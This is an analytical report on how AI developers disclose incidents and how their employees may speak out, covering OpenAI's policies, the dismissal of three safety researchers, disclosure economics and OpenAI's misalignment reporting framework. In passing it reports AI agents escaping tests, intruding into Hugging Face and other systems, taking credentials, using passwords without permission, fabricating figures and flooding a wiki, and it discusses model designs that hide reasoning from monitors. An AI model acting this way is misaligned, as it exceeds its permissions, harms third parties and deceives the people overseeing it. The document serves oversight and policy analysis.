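|---|---|---|---|
| Trade-secret immunity, 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b) | Yes, in confidence, about a suspected violation of law | No | No |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | SEC staff only, about a possible securities violation | No | No |
| National Labor Relations Act, section 7 | Yes, for joint action on working conditions | Yes, on the same terms | Yes, on the same terms |
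| California Labor Code, section 232.5 | Yes, about working conditions | Yes, about working conditions | Yes, about working conditions |

None of these rules gives an employee a general right to correct an incident report in a newspaper.

### OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement that could have prevented them from criticizing the company's incident reports. Vox reported in May 2024 that the agreement had no end date and forbade employees to mention its existence. Those who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned, a choice that Daniel Kokotajlo faced. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision allowing it to do so should not have existed. OpenAI then released most former employees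 from the agreements.

Kokotajlo and 12 others published the "Right to Warn" letter in June. The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024) reports that they wanted researchers to be able to raise concerns inside the company and with the public without fear of retaliation. In the letter, which VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reprints in full, the signatories asked companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism over risks and to provide an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organization at the same time.

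The signatories accepted that companies should be able to protect trade secrets, and that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process if one existed. They wanted companies not to retaliate against employees who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed. None of the American statutes in the table protects employees who publish in those circumstances.

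Anonymous OpenAI employees also complained to the SEC that summer, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following whistleblower disclosure, senators demand answers from OpenAI*. The Washington Post reported their allegation that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. Rule 21F-17 would forbid such a requirement. OpenAI said its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures. In a letter the same month, Senator Schatz's office asked the company to describe its non-retaliation policies and say who its reporting channels answered to.

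### OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy

That October, OpenAI became the first frontier developer to publish its internal whistleblowing policy, according to *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that advises AI insiders. The version of 12 January 2026, OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), is 13 pages long, up from three. It predates the Hugging Face intrusion and does not specifically address incidents on which the company has already published a report.

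OpenAI's policy defines an "AI Safety Concern" as any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. Employees don't have to show that the company broke a law or that many people could die. The engineer in the previous section told her director in April that tests were running without monitoring. That concern would easily qualify, because the policy lists weaknesses in monitoring as an example. Her later complaint that the incident report was misleading fits less well, because none of the examples concern the company's public statements. She might have to present it as "Misconduct", the policy's other category, which includes violations of law or company policy.

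OpenAI prohibits any adverse action against someone who raises a concern in good faith, including subtle treatment such as isolating the person. Good faith requires only a reasonable belief. But AIWI points out that OpenAI has not used language that would clearly make the promise binding. American technology companies generally employ people "at will", which lets either side end the job without giving a reason. If OpenAI punished an employee for raising a concern that no statute covers, she might be unable to enforce the promise in court.

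OpenAI employees are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority" and do not have to tell the company first. Examples include the SEC, the National Labor Relations Board, Congress and the California attorney general. On paper, this covers more than the statutes do, because a "concern" can be about a danger that breaks no law. Journalists and evaluators do not count as outside authorities under the definition.

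OpenAI classes "unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including media leaks" as misconduct that colleagues should report. So OpenAI would allow the engineer to take her April email to the attorney general, but could discipline her for giving the same email to METR without permission. In its appendix for the European Union, however, OpenAI acknowledges that the law may protect disclosures to the media or civil society organizations, for example after an authority has failed to act.

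OpenAI's examples of misconduct also include "using non-approved communication channels" and creating or using alternative ones without authorization. OpenAI does not list the approved channels in the policy or explain how staff should communicate with an evaluator it has invited.

When an employee reports misconduct, OpenAI aims to reply within two business days, gather evidence and give an update within 30 days. Safety concerns get a review that OpenAI says is not a formal investigation. In that review, the compliance team checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and can escalate the matter to senior leaders or a board committee. If the engineer's director had the authority to run the tests unmonitored and knew the risks, the team could close her case without deciding whether he was right.

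AIWI made 13 recommendations to OpenAI on the earlier policy and finds that the new one addresses eight of them significantly or in part. It praises the separate category for safety concerns, the deadlines, and the anonymous line, which apparently any employee can use. The gaps it finds include the lack of an appeal and of any commitment to the monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors that SB 53 requires. It acknowledges that OpenAI may do these things without writing them down.

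AIWI also warns that reporting internally may be riskier than reporting externally, citing research in which internal whistleblowers account for over 90 percent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That figure does not show that internal reporting is riskier, because if most employees tell their managers first, most retaliation cases will involve internal reports even if those reports are no riskier than external ones.

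By January 2026, according to AIWI, Anthropic had published a narrower policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing severe risks. In the October 2024 version of that framework, Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop people raising safety concerns publicly. That promise would protect the engineer's opinion that an hour was too long, but not the unpublished detail in her third reply. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their whistleblowing policies by January 2026, so outsiders could not compare them with OpenAI's.

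### The dismissal of Korbak, Balesni and Wang

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had parted ways with three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organization. The case concerns how a developer distinguishes talking to evaluators from leaking, but too little is public to say whether OpenAI did so fairly.

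Korbak, Wang and Balesni describe their safety work in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak studied whether people can monitor models by reading their chain of thought, and was the technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni tested models for misaligned behavior and also worked on that investigation. Wang co-led the program that produces safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use. She also coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development, and the term was later used in a petition signed by 394 OpenAI employees.

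#### The leak investigation

The Journal gives the fullest account, which appears in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Over the summer, some researchers worried about new model designs that would reason more internally and write less of it down. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, proposed in writing that companies not adopt these designs. Balesni circulated the proposal on an internal channel whose members included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets, after OpenAI had authorized him to discuss it.

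On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the article "confused". Some of the vocabulary was soon public anyway. In a letter dated 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI how "opaque recurrence" and "recurrent depth" in Astra would affect oversight. A senator's letter does not release employees from confidentiality, and an insider who confirmed or explained the terms could still have revealed new information.

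OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak within weeks. Its security investigators called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set those messages to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them.

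OpenAI did not dispute the phone checks in its reported comments. Section 980 of California's Labor Code generally bars employers from asking for access to an employee's personal social media, defined to include text messages, unless they reasonably believe the material is relevant to an investigation of misconduct. If that exception applied, asking to see the chats was probably lawful, but the company could use them only for that investigation or a related proceeding.

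#### What OpenAI said and what the researchers said

OpenAI first said that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces a longer statement from 9 October, in which OpenAI's research leaders wrote that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers described in their letter. They denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said they generally keep employment matters private. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that the company also spoke of a "pattern of misconduct" without giving details.

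The three had published their letter to OpenAI's safety committees the day before. In it, they wrote that they had acted within "the working norms of the time". According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they denied being The Information's source, said they did not believe they had gone outside their mandates, and said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. Greenblatt also denied being the source. In its published statements, OpenAI accuses the three of mishandling information, but not of giving it to The Information.

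They disagree about what each researcher did:

- **Korbak** says OpenAI dismissed him over the way he communicated with METR and told him nothing about what he had said or when. Talking to METR was his job, he said, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). He used both OpenAI's own messaging system and Signal with Greenblatt, whom METR had hired for the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI said that nobody had approved the use of Signal but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.
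- **Balesni** says that in his exit call OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to safety organizations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.
- **Wang** says OpenAI told her the reason was repeated access to an executive's email. She had needed the access for earlier work, asked the company to remove it nearly a year before, and then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, which leaves its actual objection unclear.

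It is also unclear what the information was about. The Journal describes a leak about the internal design of models. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which could mean its computing systems. The investigation may have covered both, or the reporters may have described the same material differently.

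#### What the evidence supports so far

The conversations with Greenblatt may have been authorized even if the use of Signal was not. OpenAI's policy supports the company on Signal, because it had listed the use of non-approved channels as misconduct since January. Korbak responds that disappearing messages are a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. They protect conversations if a phone is stolen, but they also erase the record that could have shown whether he shared anything secret, which weakens his defense and OpenAI's accusation equally.

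Some circumstances favor the researchers. They say they never received a written explanation of what information they had mishandled, and they had spent months pressing the company on monitoring and outside access. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi notes that most outsiders who discussed the case believed them, given OpenAI's history. That history includes the 2024 dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner, who says the company used a pretext after he took security concerns to the board. OpenAI has said that his concerns did not lead to his departure. But the outsiders were judging OpenAI by its reputation, and none of them had seen the investigation's findings.

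OpenAI had tolerated blunt public criticism from the same people. Korbak had posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and was glad the company allowed him to say so. That makes it less likely that OpenAI fired him just for holding critical views, but executives may still have objected to his closeness to METR. A court could learn more by asking whether OpenAI had punished other employees who used Signal with outsiders, and whether executives had approved these contacts in writing.

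Neither retaliation nor misconduct has therefore been proven in the dismissals. Even if the three employees' own account is accurate, it is doubtful that the law protects them. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organization, as saying that California law protects disclosures to the government or inside the company, but not to private third parties or the press. Bullock thought the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to outside safety groups, and he withheld judgment on whether OpenAI had acted rightly.

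Bullock's point does not fully settle the question, because the researchers had also raised concerns internally. Korbak says he told colleagues METR would not get enough access, and all three say they warned about designs that would be harder to monitor. If one of those warnings was protected under SB 53 or section 1102.5 and contributed to the dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed the person anyway. A general argument for more outside access might not be protected, since a person can make it without alleging a violation or a catastrophic danger.

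By the start of December, news organizations had reported no lawsuit or labor-board charge by any of the three, though employees have six months to file such a charge. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October to ask what the researchers had shared and with whom, why this justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They wanted answers by 13 November and called the three "apparent whistleblowers". Whether the three were whistleblowers is part of the dispute.

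Balesni had worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. Instead, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators on 16 November, although thezvi argues that the terms fall short of what Altman had promised in September.

### Reasons for secrecy and their effect on later reports

Developers have good reasons to keep some facts about an incident secret after publishing a report. An employee who described exactly how agents had entered a system could help criminals copy the attack. OpenAI had alerted more than 100 outside organizations to misaligned activity by early October, and some of them may have needed time to repair their systems. Secrecy is less justified once those systems are repaired, but confidentiality agreements rarely expire at that point.

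Incident records also contain other people's information. The July logs probably include Hugging Face users' credentials and material from the company's private code repositories. Neither OpenAI nor its employees have a right to publish this information. An insider can usually describe what happened without revealing it, for example by saying that agents took credentials but not naming the owners.

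Trade secrets are harder to separate from safety. A design that hides more of a model's reasoning makes the model harder to supervise, but it may also be very valuable to competitors. Like OpenAI, Anthropic guards such information. According to Hindustan Times, it has told staff to share information with METR but excluded categories such as model architectures. An employee could still say that a new model writes down less of its reasoning without explaining how the design works. As in *Altavion*, the general fact may be public while the details remain secret.

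None of these reasons applies to the fact that a manager received a warning, or to the date he dismissed it. The two employees who spoke to The New York Times revealed mostly facts of this kind. A typical confidentiality agreement still covers such facts, because it protects non-public information in general.

Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise concerns, and The Hans India quotes Wang as worrying that employees will be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". Korbak and Wang both have an interest in the dispute, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff. OpenAI replies that many of its researchers already work productively with outside safety organizations. Still, the fear is plausible whatever the three did, because their colleagues do not know which conduct the three lost their jobs for.

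Regulators could lose information too, because employees may not realize that they can lawfully speak to them. In its lawsuit, California says that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the state. If California is right, an insider could fill some of the gaps, but only if she knows that the rules against talking to evaluators don't stop her from going to the attorney general.

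In their letter, the three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organizations. Such rules could list the approved channels and the technical subjects that need permission, and set how long staff must keep their messages. They could also allow employees to disclose to an evaluator who received a warning and when. The company could then protect its designs and other people's data, and an engineer could correct a date in an incident report without guessing whether she would lose her job.

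## Why a developer would publish an incident, and how much of it

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, not to the public. OpenAI still published a 37-page account of the Hugging Face intrusion on its website, and in September 2026 it promised to publish accounts of smaller failures routinely. Publishing carries legal risk. California's attorney general, for example, cites one of OpenAI's own disclosures in his lawsuit. Whether a company thinks the risk is worth taking depends largely on what it expects to happen if it stays silent, including whether its employees will speak out.

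### What makes a disclosure voluntary

Companies tend to call a disclosure voluntary whenever no law required it. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, used the word this way when he explained the company's new reporting plans to Axios. He said there was no industry-wide framework, so OpenAI was "taking this step voluntarily" (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*).

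The US Justice Department uses a stricter definition to decide which companies deserve leniency for reporting their own crimes. According to the National Law Review's summary of the March 2026 version, the company must come forward in good faith, before the department knows of the misconduct or "an imminent threat of disclosure exists". It must have had no earlier duty to report, and it must act reasonably promptly after learning of the misconduct. An earlier department policy put the burden of proving promptness on the company. The condition about imminent disclosure matters because a company that confesses the day before a newspaper prints the story tells the authorities little they would not soon have known.

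By this test, only an unprompted disclosure is voluntary. A disclosure is prompted if no law requires it but someone else has exposed the facts or is about to, and compelled if the company has a legal duty to make it. OpenAI prepared for compelled disclosure in May by publishing its Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how its practices, including incident response, fit the requirements of California and the EU.

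The clearest prompted disclosure of 2026 came from OpenAI. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a dormant German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such behavior, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Two anonymous sources told Reuters, which first published the researchers' findings, that OpenAI had known for weeks, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard for Revealing AI Alignment*.

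OpenAI's 21 July announcement about Hugging Face is harder to classify as voluntary or prompted. Hugging Face had already disclosed the intrusion, so OpenAI's confirmation of it was prompted. But the public did not yet know whose model was responsible, and OpenAI disclosed this a day after finding out. That disclosure may also have been prompted, because OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face about the credentials and could expect the company to work out why. One announcement can therefore contain both voluntary and prompted facts, and calling all of it voluntary gives the company too much credit.

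### Paying companies to report themselves

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell set out the standard economic argument for leniency in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). Suppose the fine for an offense is $1 million and the authorities catch one offender in ten. A company that stays quiet faces an expected fine of $100,000. If the authorities set the fine for companies that confess slightly below $100,000, the company will prefer to confess. Companies deciding whether to break the law face almost the same expected penalty as before, so the discount barely weakens deterrence.

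The authorities gain because they no longer need to investigate the companies that confess. Companies that dislike risk also gain, because they trade a small chance of a ruinous fine for a modest fine that is certain. Robert Innes later added that an offender who reports can start repairing the damage earlier. For an AI developer, this may matter more than the savings on investigation. If a developer's agents have stolen another company's credentials, for example, that company can't revoke those credentials until it learns of the theft.

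By the same argument, protecting insiders can make companies more candid. If employees who speak to the authorities raise the chance of detection from one in ten to three in ten, the expected fine for silence rises to $300,000, and a company will accept a larger fine for confessing. The authorities can get this result without raising the maximum fine. In Kaplow and Shavell's basic model, a company either reports or does not, but real companies can also report part of what happened.

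### The Justice Department's 120-day rule

The Justice Department offers a discount much like the one in the model. If a company voluntarily reports its own crime, cooperates fully and repairs the damage, the department will usually decline to prosecute, although the company must give up its profits from the crime. According to The National Law Review, full cooperation means handing over facts and evidence as the company finds them, without waiting to be asked. A company that reports only the less damaging facts therefore risks losing the discount.

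Covington (2024), a law firm, explains that until August 2024 a company could also lose the discount because an employee had reached the department first. A company in that position had less reason to come forward. That month, the department's Criminal Division started a whistleblower award program and changed its rule for companies. The amendment published by the Department of Justice covers whistleblowers who report both to the company and to the department. Even if the whistleblower reached the department first, the company still qualifies if it reports the conduct within 120 days of receiving the internal report and meets the other conditions.

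The March 2026 policy is stricter. A company must now report "as soon as reasonably practicable" and within 120 days at most, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Doubles Down and Commits to Departmentwide Corporate Enforcement Policy*. It cannot wait for its own investigation to finish if that would take longer, according to another article in The National Law Review.

The Department of Justice thus makes an exception to its own rule about what counts as voluntary. Once an insider has gone to prosecutors, exposure is more than imminent, and they may already be investigating what the company later reports. The department's reason is practical, as *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement* describes the program as a way to get companies to disclose misconduct when they learn about it. A company's account is also still useful after a whistleblower's, because the company has records that she may never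 have seen.

The exception applies only if the whistleblower also reported inside the company, which gives the company a reason to treat internal whistleblowers well. If an employee is afraid of her managers and goes straight to prosecutors, the company may learn about the problem too late to qualify. The SEC's award rules, which also allow 120 days, give employees a reason to report internally first.

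An outer limit of 120 days would be very long for AI incidents, though. If an OpenAI employee had reported the agents' escape internally on 8 July, the limit would have run until 5 November, but the agents were in Hugging Face's systems within days. California allows only 15 days for a critical safety incident.

The department's policy will also rarely apply directly to AI incidents. It concerns crimes, and American computer-crime law generally requires someone to have acted knowingly or intentionally, which would be hard to show of a company whose agents escaped from a test. Lawyers also differ on whether telling only another agency qualifies. One of the two National Law Review articles says it generally does not, while the other says it may "if appropriate under the circumstances". And a company can satisfy the policy by informing prosecutors without telling the public.

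### When silence looks like bad news

Some economists have argued that companies will publish bad news even without a discount, because the public will otherwise assume something worse. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each developed this "unraveling" argument in 1981 for sellers who know more than buyers about the quality of their goods.

Suppose four AI developers have each had one incident, with severities of 1, 2, 3 and 4. If none of them publishes, the public assumes the average, 2.5, for each. The developers with severities of 1 and 2 look worse than they should, so they publish. The public now knows that the two silent developers have severities of 3 and 4, and assumes 3.5 for each. The developer with severity 3 then gains by publishing too, which leaves only the worst developer silent, and the public can infer that its severity is 4.

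The argument depends on three demanding conditions: publishing costs little, developers cannot lie in a report without readers finding out, and readers know that each developer has an incident to disclose. Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that the process can stop if outsiders do not know whether a company has any information, because its silence might mean only that it has nothing to disclose.

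Dye's point applies to the four developers if there are six others that have had no incident but cannot prove it. If all ten are silent, their average severity is only 1. The developer with severity 1 gains nothing by publishing, and the three with more serious incidents would make themselves look worse. All four therefore stay silent, and doing so harms them very little.

The DSEwiki episode fits this case well. Almost nobody used the wiki, so few outsiders had any reason to suspect that agents had filled it with messages, and they could infer nothing from OpenAI's silence. After the researchers published their findings, silence would have looked like evasion. An insider can have the same effect by revealing very little. If she told the public only which four of the ten developers had had incidents, silence would again look like bad news.

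Dye's reasoning also applies to what a company omits from a report it does publish. Readers of OpenAI's August report knew that an incident had happened, but not whether employees had warned executives about monitoring. A report that omits a warning looks the same as one from a company that never received a warning, so readers could draw no conclusion from the omission until The New York Times reported the employees' emails.

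People may not be suspicious enough even when they know that something is missing. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in a laboratory experiment, published as *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). In each round, one player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to another player or leave the message blank, but could not lie. The second player then guessed the number. The second player earned more money for a more accurate guess, while the first earned more for a higher one.

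If unraveling were complete, players would hide only the number 1, and a blank message would always lead to a guess of 1. In fact, players showed high numbers and often withheld low ones, and many receivers guessed too high when the message was blank. The players who hid their numbers had accurate expectations, on average, about what receivers would guess. Receivers became more skeptical when they repeatedly learned the true number after guessing.

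The experiment made skepticism unusually easy, because everyone knew that a number existed and that the other player had seen it. Dye's problem therefore did not arise, yet people were still too trusting. The stakes were small, though, and professional readers such as regulators and rival developers may be more suspicious than laboratory subjects. The players needed feedback, which readers of incident reports seldom get because they rarely learn what a company left out. Later reports by insiders are one of the few ways they can find out.

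### A worked example

A company deciding what to publish can compare the expected cost of hiding the incident, publishing part of it and publishing all of it. The figures below are invented and could be in millions of dollars.

Suppose full disclosure does a developer 20 units of harm through bad press, lost customers and legal trouble. Hiding the incident does 100 units of harm if someone exposes it and none otherwise. If the chance of exposure is 0.4, the expected harm from hiding is 40, so full disclosure is better.

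Now suppose the developer can publish a partial report, which admits the incident but omits the managers' mistakes. The developer loses 5 immediately, and another 100 if someone exposes the rest. The chance of exposure depends on how publication affects insiders. If they conclude that the matter is closed, or fear punishment for contradicting the company, the chance might fall to 0.1. The expected loss is then 5 + 10 = 15, less than from full disclosure. If insiders remain protected and willing to speak, the chance stays at 0.4 and the expected loss is 5 + 40 = 45, so the developer should publish everything.

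Protection can also hurt an honest company. Suppose the developer publishes everything, and insiders then repeat what it has already said. Each account brings another round of headlines and questions from regulators. If this adds a loss of 25, the developer's loss from full disclosure rises to 45, and hiding the incident, with a loss of 40, becomes its best choice.

| Choice | Publication silences insiders | Insiders stay protected | Insiders stay protected, and repeating a full disclosure costs the company 25 |
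|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the incident | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Publish part of it | 15 | 45 | 45 |
| Publish all of it | 20 | 20 | 45 |
| Cheapest choice | Publish part | Publish all | Hide |

The example supports both sides of the dispute over later reports. A rule that bars insiders from speaking after a company publishes rewards companies for publishing only part of the truth. But if a company is harmed enough when insiders repeat what it published, protecting those insiders can discourage companies from publishing at all.

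The strength of each argument depends on the numbers. A partial report beats full disclosure only if the chance of exposure falls below 0.15, so insiders need only be reasonably likely to speak for full disclosure to be the better choice. Hiding beats full disclosure only if repetition costs more than 20, which is more than the entire cost of the original disclosure. Accounts that tell the public nothing new are unlikely to cost that much. Protection may also make insiders more likely to reveal a hidden incident. If it raised that chance from 0.4 to 0.5, hiding would cost 50, and full disclosure would again cost the least, even with the extra 25.

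The result also depends on how harshly the public and the authorities treat a partial report once they know what it left out. The example assumes that exposure costs the company 100 whether it published a partial report or nothing. If people were more forgiving of a company that had admitted the incident, and exposure cost it only 30, a partial report would cost 5 + 12 = 17 and be cheaper than full disclosure even with insiders protected. SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that publishes a misleading partial report may break a law that it would not have broken by publishing nothing. The ban discourages half-truths, but it could also make silence more attractive.

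One reason OpenAI gives for publishing its cases is that they may help other developers find problems in their own systems, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI flags six instances of misaligned behaviour of AI models*. Most of that benefit goes to other companies and the public, so a developer that considered only its own interests would publish less than would be best for everyone.

### OpenAI's misalignment reporting framework

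OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, posted on 16 September 2026 with six reports, sets out how the company will decide which cases to publish. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* notes that OpenAI described its earlier disclosures as "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" and said it had often waited until it could combine several cases in one report.

No law required the framework, but OpenAI promised it only after Reuters had exposed the wiki episode. The six reports themselves, though, look mostly unprompted. According to Constantin (2026), in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*, all of them concern unreleased research models or training runs. Outsiders would have had little chance of finding these incidents. In one, a model searched public code for exposed passwords to online services, used one without permission while looking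 for a company's earnings, and invented the figures when it could not find them. Publishing cases like this is good evidence that OpenAI discloses more than what others are about to reveal.

Any OpenAI employee can flag a suspected case. The safety and alignment teams then establish what happened, what remains unknown and whether it affected anyone outside the company. They assign the case to one of three tracks, which Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes.

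| Track | Cases | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Little further investigation needed | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | More technical review needed | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Complex cases, especially those involving third parties | No fixed date |

According to a Hindi-language article by ETV Bharat, OpenAI will report behavior that reveals a new kind of unsafe conduct, a gap in its safeguards or a mistaken assumption about its models. Examples include acting without permission, coordinating with other models and evading human oversight. A case can qualify even if it caused no harm and is not part of a pattern. Each published report should explain what happened, what harm it did, how OpenAI discovered it and what the company will do next.

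The framework's strongest feature is that OpenAI has committed itself in advance. A company that decides case by case can repeat the calculation in the worked example and hide the incidents it can hide with the least harm to itself. OpenAI will find it harder to explain why it kept quiet about a case that meets its published criteria and deadlines. It has also said it will publish before it fully understands or has fixed the behavior, which removes a common reason for waiting.

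But the short deadlines apply only to the simpler cases. OpenAI has acknowledged that the Hugging Face incident would have gone on the track for larger investigations, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The wiki episode might well have too, since the agents wrote on someone else's website. An incident that harms outsiders can therefore take longer to reach the public than one that never left OpenAI's computers. The delay is reasonable because the company may need to warn the victims and let them repair their systems first. The victims may also discover the incident themselves, which limits how long OpenAI can wait. Still, the staff who choose the track have more influence over timing than one would expect from the numbers 6 and 12.

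OpenAI may publish a first notice before an investigation ends, but Fried and Sabin report that security, legal and responsible-disclosure obligations can delay the details. Responsible disclosure means giving the owner of a vulnerable system time to fix it before describing the flaw publicly. That reason for delay ends once the owner has fixed the system. Legal obligations are harder to limit. They could include only duties such as obeying a court order or keeping a promise of confidentiality to a victim. But if OpenAI also counted its lawyers' advice to say nothing during a lawsuit, it could delay an embarrassing report for years.

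The criteria also leave room for judgment. OpenAI said it had not disclosed the wiki episode because it was not a security incident and resembled behavior already reported, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. The framework addresses the first reason, since a case no longer has to be a security breach, but it addresses the second less fully. OpenAI may now publish repeated cases of a known problem, but it gives priority to new mechanisms and meaningful changes, so staff could still decide not to report another improvised message board.

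Readers also cannot tell how much is missing. OpenAI said that the six reports were not a comprehensive account of known cases and did not reflect the full range of severity, and the oldest case dated from October 2025. This is Dye's problem again, because a month without a report may mean either that nothing happened or that staff decided against publishing. With little effort, and without revealing any technical details, OpenAI could reduce the doubt by regularly publishing the number of cases that employees had flagged, the number on each track and the number it had decided not to publish.

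The framework also covers managers' conduct much less than models' behavior. OpenAI defines misalignment as behavior that conflicts with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. The employees' emails about weak monitoring described no such behavior. OpenAI could follow the framework, publish a full account of an agent's escape within six business days, and still omit that an executive had received a warning and prioritized the release date.

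OpenAI's safety and alignment teams make the first decision about what to publish. This is sensible, since they understand the behavior and have less reason than the sales or legal departments to keep it quiet. But they work for the company, and so do the people who hear appeals. If an employee thinks OpenAI should disclose a case and her colleagues overrule her, she can take it to senior leadership. That could correct an honest mistake by the reviewers, but it is a weak remedy if the report would embarrass those leaders, as a report on the emails might have.

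If the leaders also refuse, the employee can still go to an outside authority under OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy. By then she may have a dated record showing that she flagged the case and that the company decided not to publish it. Such a record makes her account more credible and the company's silence harder to excuse, so executives who know about it have more reason to publish before she reports the case outside the company.

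## How complete and how prompt self-disclosure has been

OpenAI's reporting framework sets deadlines for the cases its staff decide to publish, but outsiders never learn how many cases staff chose not to publish. Completeness and delay help to judge how far the public can rely on what developers disclose. Completeness can mean the share of a developer's incidents that it has published, or the share of the material facts about one incident that its report contains. A fact is material if it would change a reader's view of how serious the incident was, what caused it or how the company handled it. Delay is the time between the developer learning of an incident and telling the public.

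### Estimating completeness

Readers can count the incidents a developer has reported, but they also need to know how many occurred to work out what share was reported. A developer that has published 12 incidents, for example, may have disclosed all of its incidents or only 12 of 120.

Researchers can estimate how complete a developer's disclosures are by comparing them with a list of incidents from another source. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Suppose a developer has published 12 incidents and outside researchers have found 10, of which the developer had disclosed 4, or 40 percent. If that share also holds for the incidents the researchers missed, the developer has had about 30 incidents (12 ÷ 0.4), and about 18 of them are missing from its reports.

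The estimate is reliable only if the developer's and outsiders' lists of AI incidents are independent, and they are not. Outsiders mostly find incidents that leave traces on other people's systems. Developers have the most reason to publish those same incidents, so the lists overlap too much and the developer looks more open than it is. But researchers also have little reason to announce an incident the company has already published, which reduces the overlap and makes the developer look less open. Outsiders found two of OpenAI's 2026 incidents, the Hugging Face intrusion and the agents' posts on the German wiki, before OpenAI had published either. The formula then gives a completeness of zero, which is wrong, because OpenAI has since published several incidents nobody else had found.

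A search of all the developer's records is a better second source. In July 2026 Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet and found six in which a model had broken into a real organization's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives both figures, so readers can calculate a rate of about one run in 23,500, though they still have to trust that Anthropic searched well.

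### Measuring delay

Disclosure delay is the time between a company learning of an incident and disclosing it, but the starting date can be unclear because people in the same company learn different things at different times. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July and announced this the next day. It took much longer to disclose that agents had used a message board. An internal team saw an agent using one in late May, and Fortune reports that OpenAI first disclosed it in a talk on 5 August, about ten weeks later.

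Disclosure delays are also measured only from when the developer learns of an incident, so a developer that rarely checks its logs can have short delays. Anthropic's earliest break-in happened in April, but the company did not find it until July. An OpenAI model uploaded a file to a public hosting service in October 2025 so that it could cite the file as a source, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. OpenAI discovered this on 25 May 2026, according to Financial Express. The months before discovery can matter more to the owner of a system that agents have broken into than the days between discovery and publication.

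### The incidents from 2023 to 2026

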